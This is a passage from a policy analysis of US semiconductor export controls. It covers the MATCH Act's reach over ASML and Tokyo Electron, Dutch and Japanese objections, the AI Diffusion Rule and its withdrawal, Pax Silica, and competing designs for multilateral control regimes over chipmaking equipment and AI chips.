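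McGuire also said that the legislation would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would partly answer the allies' complaint that Washington asks them to give up sales while Nvidia keeps its own. CNAS, which supports the MATCH Act, had argued in April that the United States could not expect real support from allies unless it also tightened its controls on chips.

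### The case for a deadline

CNAS mainly argues that no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market, even if it shares the long-term concern, and that a common deadline means none has to go first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) adds that the threat is credible because it is automatic. Allies took 9 to 11 months to follow the American controls of October 2022, and without a legal deadline they had little reason to hurry.

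This argument fits some machines better than others. If a Japanese maker of etching machines stops selling to China, an American competitor may take its customers, so it benefits from a promise that both will stop on the same day. ASML has hardly any competition in immersion lithography, so if it stopped selling to China it would lose most of the same sales whatever other countries did. The Dutch government is therefore not waiting for another country to act, and the deadline works on it as a threat but does little to solve a coordination problem.

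Supporters also argue that the current rules are unfair to American toolmakers, which are barred from servicing advanced Chinese plants while ASML and Tokyo Electron are not. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that American firms could lose their customers while China still gets its machines. American firms have lost business, but the three largest still sold more to China in 2024 than ASML and Tokyo Electron combined.

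ChinaTalk sees another advantage in having Congress write the controls. The president could tell Beijing that he has no power to trade them away, which would take them out of trade negotiations. China might then retaliate less, as the Soviet Union did in 1974 when Congress denied it normal trade terms against the administration's wishes. Allies could also gain, since a statute is harder to bargain away than the BIS rules that Washington suspended in 2025. But ChinaTalk goes too far in calling the controls almost immutable, because both House texts from April expire after five years. ChinaTalk itself expects that the administration could still negotiate over how strictly it enforces the Act.

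### Why an ally might refuse anyway

An ally that ignores the deadline faces roughly the same ban it would have had to adopt itself, so refusing leaves it little worse off than complying. Washington also might not carry out the threat.

Let L be what the ally loses by stopping the sales, after subtracting any gain in its own security. If it refuses and Washington acts, it also bears a cost B from having American officials decide its firms' licences. If it adopts the controls itself, China may punish it for doing so by choice, at a cost R. The ally does better to adopt the controls only if the probability that Washington will act is greater than

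(L + R) / (L + B)

Suppose L is $5 billion a year and B is $1 billion. If China would treat the ally the same whether it adopted the ban by choice or had it imposed, R is zero, and the ally gives in only if it thinks the chance of American action is above 83%. If acting by choice would bring $0.5 billion of extra retaliation, the threshold rises to 92%. At $1 billion, the ally never does better by giving in, and can instead let Washington impose the ban and tell Beijing that it objected.

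These numbers are invented, but they help explain why supporters care so much about an automatic trigger. A threat that Washington would probably but not certainly carry out is too weak. The formula also shows that Washington could get more from the same threat by raising B, making the exemption more valuable, for example by attaching faster licences for other goods to it. The relief clause works against this by leaving the reward to officials' discretion.

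R could also be negative. If China used its April 2026 rules on extraterritorial foreign laws to punish compliance with American law, but tolerated a Dutch law with the same effect, the Netherlands would have a reason to legislate. If acting under its own law reduced retaliation by $2 billion, the Netherlands would give in at any probability above 50%.

### Reactions in Europe, Japan and China

The Dutch government has objected more and more forcefully. In November it told Politico that the Act's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that his main priority was to get the Act out of the defence bill, because its inclusion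 made it much more likely to become law. He also argued that the Act would hurt Europe's industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

The Dutch government has tried to make this a European dispute. Sjoerdsma planned to raise it with EU trade ministers on 30 November, and ten members of parliament proposed a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the Act's extraterritorial provisions. ASML also opposed the Act, warning of knock-on effects across the chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*).

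The Netherlands objects to the Act's method as well as its cost. It has added controls of its own since 2023, so it accepts that some machines should not go to China, but it opposes a law that lets another country decide which ones.

Japan has similar commercial reasons to object. CSIS names Nikon, Canon and ASML among the Act's main targets, and Tokyo Electron depends more on China than the large American toolmakers do. But Japanese firms compete directly with American ones in etching and deposition, so Japan would gain more than the Netherlands from a rule that bound everyone at once.

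China's power over a toolmaker is greatest inside China. Beijing can't make ASML build a machine in the Netherlands, but ASML's service engineers in China work for a subsidiary that is subject to Chinese law. Beijing could press that subsidiary to tell its staff that they can disregard instructions from the Dutch head office, as Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary did during the Nexperia dispute. CSIS also points to China's Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security, issued in April 2026, which combine export controls and measures against foreign sanctions in a single framework. CSIS expects a sweeping American law to make Beijing use these powers sooner.

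### Sovereignty and trust

The 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe is a discouraging precedent for the United States. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on the pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later.

ChinaTalk argues that the comparison between the MATCH Act and Reagan's pipeline order is weaker than it looks. Reagan issued his order with little consultation, whereas Washington has negotiated over chipmaking equipment for years. European leaders also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the MATCH Act mainly threatens the revenue of a few companies. The Netherlands and Japan have also, in effect, already accepted the foreign direct product rule where it stops banned tools from reaching China through other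 countries.

The last point seems weaker than the others. A government can welcome American action against a smuggler in a third country and still object when the same rule applies to its largest technology company. Sjoerdsma has also called the Dutch position a matter of national interest, which makes it harder to treat the dispute as being about company revenue.

Even if the Dutch government told ASML to ignore an American ban, ASML would probably obey it. ASML gets the light sources for its machines from Cymer, an American company it owns, so losing access to American technology could stop production for every customer. An EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The EU invoked it in 2018 when the United States restored sanctions on Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway.

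Supporters and critics disagree about how much more this approach would damage allies' trust. CNAS argues that relations with allies have already absorbed major shocks, and that one more firm action is unlikely to break them. But CSIS argues that after such shocks, including tariffs and repeated threats to invade a NATO member's territory, domestic politics in the Netherlands and Japan don't favour closer cooperation that requires changes in the law.

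Those changes could be difficult. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands has general powers to restrict servicing or named customers, and the Act would require both kinds of restriction. The Netherlands did control items outside the Wassenaar list in 2023, so CSIS overstates the limits when it writes that neither country can. After the January 2023 understanding, Japan took about 175 days to bring its new controls into force and the Netherlands took about 215, although they only had to add machines to existing lists. Both would have missed a 150-day deadline but met a 240-day one.

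A longer deadline also gives Chinese buyers more time to stock up. The April texts require officials to report what they have done to prevent this, but only if they ask for an extension. Chinese firms have been able to read the bill since April. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose in the third quarter, but it varies so much between quarters that early buying may not be the reason.

### Will firms remove American parts?

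Critics of extraterritorial rules have long warned that foreign firms will avoid American parts to escape them. In the worked case, replacing $2 million of parts in a $60 million machine was enough to escape the minimum-content rule, which suggests that the risk is serious there. To escape the foreign direct product rule, however, a toolmaker would have to find chips made without American equipment or software. No large supplier of such chips exists outside China, and using Chinese chips would create other problems for a Dutch toolmaker.

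The risk grows over time because a toolmaker that expects American controls to keep widening has reason to choose a Japanese component for its next design, even if the change brings no immediate relief from the controls. American parts suppliers would then lose sales, and Washington would have less leverage over the next generation of machines.

### Whether the controls would work on servicing

The Act could have its largest effect on the machines already in China, because they depend on regular servicing. Some experts ChinaTalk cites think the restricted tools would stop working within a year without their makers' support. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because ASML and Tokyo Electron hire many of their field engineers in China, either directly or through subcontractors. If the companies left, Chinese plants could offer those engineers higher pay to keep servicing the machines.

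Parts would be harder to replace than people. An immersion machine regularly needs new lasers, which come from Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk finds the Act too vague to tell whether these suppliers could keep delivering once ASML is barred from working on the machine, and it expects the administration to enforce no more than it has to. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply some lasers, and unauthorised dealers already sell copied parts. Chinese etching and deposition machines could replace many foreign ones, but China has no lithography machine comparable to ASML's, so advanced production could stop for years if ASML's machines failed.

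Successful controls would hurt other chip buyers. CSIS warns that CXMT and YMTC, China's two main memory makers, rely heavily on ASML's machines, and that losing their output would worsen a severe shortage. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation sees CXMT's growth in high-bandwidth memory as evidence that the present controls are too weak. Both can be right, because a control that stopped CXMT from supplying Huawei would also reduce the memory available for phones and servers.

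Critics also argue that the Act would speed up China's efforts to make its own machines. CNAS replies that Chinese engineers already learn from the foreign machines they buy and the people who service them. China is also promoting domestic equipment without the Act. CSIS describes a December 2025 rule that requires chip plants to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers. Yet Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs, so China cannot yet replace ASML, although it has wanted to for some time.

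### Does compulsion save on coordination?

If the United States compelled its allies to comply, it could skip the slowest part of building a common control, which is getting every government to agree on the list. American officials would write the list, and no ally could veto it. This could work quickly for exports of complete machines, because a few large firms make them, every sale is easy to notice, and the firms can't do without American technology. The threat alone might be enough if it persuaded allies to legislate first. The exemptions of 2022 had that effect for controls on Russia, though most of those governments already wanted to act.

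For servicing and parts, compulsion mostly postpones the costs. BIS would have to find out which engineer visited which plant and where a small Japanese supplier sent its valves. Japanese and Dutch officials could check this much more easily, but a government that had fought the Act would have little reason to put its inspectors to work for it. Washington would still need to negotiate for their help, and for help with matters outside the Act, such as chips in foreign data centres. (Congress is considering further compulsion as well, in the STRIDE Act, which would have the State Department recommend new uses of the foreign direct product rule.)

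The five-year limit in the April texts makes it matter more whether Washington persuades an ally or compels it. If the Netherlands adopted its own controls on servicing, they would remain in force after the Act expired. If Washington imposed the controls, BIS might keep them under its general powers, but a later administration could drop them, and Dutch law would still allow the servicing.

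## Core groups, outer rings and separate groups for each technology

The United States can pressure a few machine makers to comply with its controls, but to stop diversion and remote access it needs officials in many other countries to inspect cargo, company records and data centres. Several designs are meant to secure that help without giving every government a veto. In most of them, a core country or group decides what to control, and others apply matching rules in return for easier access to technology. Governments can also form a separate group for each technology, so that a country votes on controls for the machines it makes but not for the chips it only buys.

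### CoCom's agreements with outsiders

In the 1980s, neutral countries such as Switzerland, Austria and Finland made or resold advanced goods but did not want to join CoCom, the Western embargo body. Under Section 5(k) of the US Export Administration Act, if a country outside CoCom agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, American officials would license exports to it as if it were a member. All three countries eventually received this treatment.

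Governments that signed these agreements had no seat at CoCom in Paris and no say over its control list. In return for policing their own traders, they got American technology with less paperwork. Washington judged whether their controls were comparable "in practice", so a neutral government could run similar controls under its own law without publicly joining the embargo. It is hard to say how much leakage the agreements stopped, since most of them came only a few years before CoCom ended.

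### Matching national lists

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced a worldwide licence requirement for certain quantum, chipmaking and additive-manufacturing items that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not added to its control lists. It also created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries with equivalent controls. American firms can export covered items to those countries, and the countries can re-export them to one another, without a US licence.

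The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alone decides, item by item, which countries qualify for License Exception IEC. Its *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) listed 14 foreign countries by 2 December 2024. The table gives their starting dates for three kinds of item.

| Country | Dry-etching machines for chips | Quantum computers | Additive-manufacturing machines |
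|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Italy | 6 September | 6 September | 6 September |
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Spain | 6 September | 6 September | Not eligible |
| Japan | 6 September | 17 September | Not eligible |
| Finland | 17 September | 17 September | 17 September |
| Denmark | 17 September | 17 September | Not eligible |
| Norway | 1 November | 1 November | 1 November |
| Netherlands | 2 December | 2 December | 2 December |
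| New Zealand, Slovenia | 2 December | 2 December | Not eligible |

Only Britain, Italy, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands qualified for every item on the list. South Korea and Taiwan did not qualify for any.

This was much faster than Wassenaar. Finland's new export control law took effect on 15 September, and BIS recognised it two days later. Norway waited about a month. These dates leave out the "extensive discussions" BIS held with partners beforehand, but no government had to wait for the slowest one.

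But the exception probably persuaded few governments to adopt controls, since France, Britain and several others had acted before it existed. The reward is also small. BIS already presumes that it will approve licences for a group of friendly countries that includes South Korea, so a government that qualifies saves its firms from applying for licences they would nearly always have received.

A country could also copy an entry, approve every sale to China and still meet the published standard, because BIS compares the technical wording of the two lists. BIS could remove the country for this, but it would first have to learn how the country handles its licences.

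CSIS reports that experts see this kind of exception as the future of export controls, and describes the system as a de facto multilateral regime. That description seems generous, since the participants have no common licensing policy. But the system does allow membership to differ by technology. New Zealand counts as a partner on quantum computers but not on additive manufacturing, and neither decision affects anyone else. American law still requires the United States to try to add these items to the multilateral Wassenaar list, so the exception can also cover them in the meantime.

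### Tiers of buyers

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. The first contained the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that BIS would exempt the first tier from licensing, presume approval of licence applications for the second and presume refusal for the third, which included China. Most of the world was in the second tier, where each country had a ceiling of roughly 50,000 advanced chips for ordinary purchases. A government could double its ceiling by signing a security agreement with Washington.

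The ceilings were meant to limit diversion, since traders in a country that can import only 50,000 chips can't divert more than that. But they also limited honest buyers, and the ranking offended governments that considered themselves close allies. Ten EU states were in the first tier and 17, including Poland, were in the second, although goods move freely among all 27. The European Commission objected that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the second tier too.

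On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule. One reason it gave was the harm to relations with dozens of countries in the rule's second tier. American chip companies had also protested. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how much smuggling the tiers would have stopped.

Critics also warned that tiers would push second-tier buyers towards Chinese suppliers. In the short run those suppliers have little to offer, because Huawei makes too few AI chips to supply China and also equip many foreign data centres. Each chip it sold abroad would leave one fewer for Chinese developers, so a government trying to hold back Chinese AI might accept those sales.

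The objection is stronger over a decade. A country that builds its data centres and trains its engineers around Chinese technology will have less to lose when Washington later threatens to cut it off. It may also be less willing to allow American inspections. Malaysia's reported plan for separate American and Chinese AI systems would prepare it to rely on either. A ceiling does less of this damage if the country can raise it by cooperating.

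#### After the Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally removed the Diffusion Rule. It also requires new licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, which in effect form a smaller ring of suspected transit countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House.

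BIS also warned that any country that "tolerates evasion" could face import restrictions, more chip licensing or a lower status in the American system, and that its companies could go onto the Entity List. In July, BIS gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment. Washington now ranks buyers partly through separate bargains, which offends fewer governments at once than a worldwide table did. But this leaves Malaysia's government unsure what to do. It has to convince Washington that the risk of diversion has fallen, whereas the 2024 exception lets a government copy a published entry.

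Washington also sorts companies, using lists of approved chip designers and packaging firms created by a rule that was issued the day after the Diffusion Rule and is still in force. A factory that makes an advanced processor for a designer who is not approved or authorised must presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule left such designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. With lists of companies, an honest firm can be approved even if its country is distrusted, but BIS has to examine each firm, and a small designer in Indonesia may find approval much harder to get than a large American one would.

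### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chain for chips and AI, has grown quickly by requiring little of its members. The State Department presented it as a way to organise countries around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed the founding declaration with the United States on 12 December 2025 (Hudson Institute, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next.

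India, Finland and Sweden had also joined by June 2026, when a second summit brought in the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were due to sign the same week, which would bring the total to 24 members. These figures come from Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the partnership, as reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*).

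The declaration does not require anyone to control exports. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new chip policies, and the European Commission has confirmed that it has no legal force. Members need no veto because the declaration sets no common rules for them to vote on.

Membership is weak evidence that a government supports stricter export controls or enforces existing ones. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration on a trip to Washington that he made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. His government hoped that appearing as a reliable partner would help convince Congress that existing limits on ASML were enough, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Joining was therefore partly a way to resist a stricter control. Kazakhstan is also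 a member, yet some listed goods still flow through the country to Russia.

In November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They agreed to treat the protection of critical supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

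The working groups could become useful if they exchange warnings about buyers. But the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and Malaysia did not sign, so the group lacks three important suppliers and a major transit country. Singapore signed but got no visible relief, because Washington imposed the new chip licence requirements on it in the same week.

### Proposals for a new regime

Some proposals would keep the core small. Just Security suggests a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would begin with chipmaking equipment and later cover the rest of the chip supply chain. Membership would be voluntary, with trade agreements as a reward for joining and the MATCH Act as a threat against countries that stay out. The proposal doesn't specify how the six would vote.

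Voting rules matter even in a group of six, because if each member had a veto, Taiwan could block a rule on lithography machines, which it does not make. One alternative is to let only the countries that supply an item, or an essential part of it, decide on that item. The Netherlands, Japan, Germany and the United States would set the rules for lithography, and South Korea would join them for memory equipment. A supplier could still refuse to restrict its own sales, as any sovereign state can, but it could not block restrictions on other countries' sales.

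The STRIDE Act, one of 22 export control bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in late April 2026, would give such a group a starting point in American law. It would direct the Secretary of State to agree with allies on a "shared set of objectives". These would cover machines, design software and staff, as well as the chemicals, gases and base materials that chip plants must keep buying after they have their machines. American controls largely miss these supplies. But the Act would bind only American officials, and it is not among the three chip bills in December's defence bill.

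Wolf proposes a broader regime, first set out with Emily Weinstein of Georgetown University in the article "COCOM's Daughter". It would work alongside Wassenaar and adopt ordinary controls that Russia and its allies block. It would also deal with matters that the existing regimes were never meant to cover, such as a rival's strategic industries and the use of commercial technology in human rights abuses.

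Wolf would set standards before building an institution. The G7 countries would agree on the powers and staff that an export control agency needs, including the power to act against a single country, a named customer or services provided by its own citizens. Japan and the Netherlands lack most of these powers. Members would also promise not to use the controls to protect their own industries. A government that met the standards would get lighter licensing. The test would therefore cover enforcement, which BIS leaves out of its 2024 exception.

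Two of the objections Wolf reports are hard to answer. The first is that governments have little incentive to join a body that mainly produces more restrictions on their firms. The second is that common interests change quickly, so temporary agreements on one technology or country may work better than a permanent regime. Wolf replies that the cooperation against Russia could fade unless governments write it into their laws and routines. That coalition has lasted more than four years without a formal regime, but its members gave up much less trade than they would in a similar coalition against China.

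A third approach, which American and EU officials discussed in January 2024, would keep Wassenaar but leave out Russia. Russia would have to consent to its own expulsion, and CSIS warns that an attempt might drive out other members and produce a "minus several" group. There are few precedents, though the South American trade bloc Mercosur suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016. EU governments have since found a way to adopt controls that Russia blocks, which gives them most of the benefit without a dispute over expulsion. They still decide licences separately, and would do so even if Russia were removed.

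CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, from January 2023, proposed a coalition broader than Wassenaar that would include Singapore, Israel and Taiwan. Its members would notify one another before exporting. Such notice could have helped in the 1990s, when China began a chipmaking programme called Project 909 and Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold it machines before American regulators had finished discussing their own firms' applications. Each government would at least have known what the others were about to approve.

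### Six countries for equipment or forty for AI chips

Small and large groups suit different technologies. The comparison below assumes that the equipment group has the six members named in Just Security, and that the AI chip group has about forty members, most of which apply the rules without voting on them.

| | Six countries, equipment | Forty countries, AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage it could stop | Backfill, repairs and parts | Smuggling and remote access |
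| Speed | Fast if suppliers agree | Fast to announce, slow to apply everywhere |
| Enforcement | Few sellers, but many parts and engineers | Many resellers and data centres |
| Legitimacy | Members bear most lost sales, but chip buyers elsewhere have no voice | More of those affected take part, though mostly without a vote |

#### Leakage

An equipment group can include nearly every major supplier country, because a country can't become a major supplier of lithography machines in a year. American, Dutch and Japanese controls already cover most advanced machines. The other three members would mainly close smaller gaps, so the group would gain most by agreeing on servicing, parts and older machines. Members would also need to apply their controls to their firms' factories in other countries.

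A chip group can rarely cover every smuggling route, since a smuggler can register a trading company in a new country within weeks. Suppose smugglers send equal numbers of chips through ten countries, and half the traffic from each closed route moves to the routes still open. Closing eight routes would stop only 40% of the trade, and closing the last two would stop the other 60%. A forty-country group that left out two busy transit countries could therefore do less than its size suggests. Among suppliers of interchangeable machines, by contrast, the first two members in the earlier example produced most of the effect.

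The chip group still has more to gain than the group for chipmaking machines. Smuggled and rented foreign chips make up a large part of China's computing power, whereas three governments have already closed off many sales of advanced chipmaking machines. Renting out chips remotely requires large data centres with a great deal of power, which are harder to move than a trading company, so a chip group could start with the governments that host these data centres.

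#### Speed and enforcement

Officials from six governments can settle a control list in one room. Forty governments would be slow to reach unanimous agreement, but outer members could adopt the core group's list unchanged. They could also write their laws so that later changes to the list apply automatically. That would save time whenever a new chip appeared, though many parliaments would refuse to let foreign officials amend their criminal law.

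The equipment group would also be easier to police because few companies sell the equipment. The hard cases involve cross-border production. BIS alleged that Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing business after the US put a customer on the Entity List. In February 2026, the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the unlicensed sales. South Korean officials with a shared customer list might have noticed the shipments leaving the country.

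For AI chips, the main difficulty is finding countries willing to enforce controls. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries will enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" with weak oversight. A group may therefore get no more than about forty members, and chips don't necessarily pass through the willing countries. The coalition against Russia, for example, had nearly forty members but not Turkey, the Emirates or Kazakhstan. Washington would do better to choose members by where chips go, and to ask some of them only for customs records and checks on data-centre tenants.

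#### Consent

Critics object that small groups make decisions that affect people who have no say in them. If six governments stopped repairs at Chinese memory plants, buyers of phones and servers in India or Brazil might pay more without being consulted. Supporters can reply that every government already decides alone what its firms may export, and that no foreign buyer has a right to a Dutch machine. This defence is reasonable for controls on complete machines but weaker for AI chips, because a chip group asks host governments to inspect companies on their own soil, and those governments can do the inspections badly.

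Making the group larger doesn't satisfy everyone. Wolf expected in 2023 that China would accuse a new regime of being an elite club that hoards technology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle", although they include India, Qatar and Singapore. French critics have described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The public may also object to an agreement its government has signed. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against Pax Silica over a proposed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. The protests were more about a building project than export controls, but the same governments may need public support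 for both.

Washington could meet part of the objection without giving anyone a veto by publishing the conditions for leaving the list of risky countries and hearing from a government before adding its country. At present, BIS is taking comments on the November rule after it took effect, with a deadline two months later, in January 2027.

#### Links between the groups

Separate groups let a country take a different role in each. The Netherlands would help decide the rules for machines and follow those for chips, while the Emirates would belong only to the chip group. But separate talks make some bargains harder. The Dutch complaint that ASML gives up sales while Nvidia sells H200s to China concerns both technologies, and neither group could settle it alone. The two groups would need to meet jointly at least occasionally, and the same depleted BIS staff would have to prepare for all the meetings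 on the American side.
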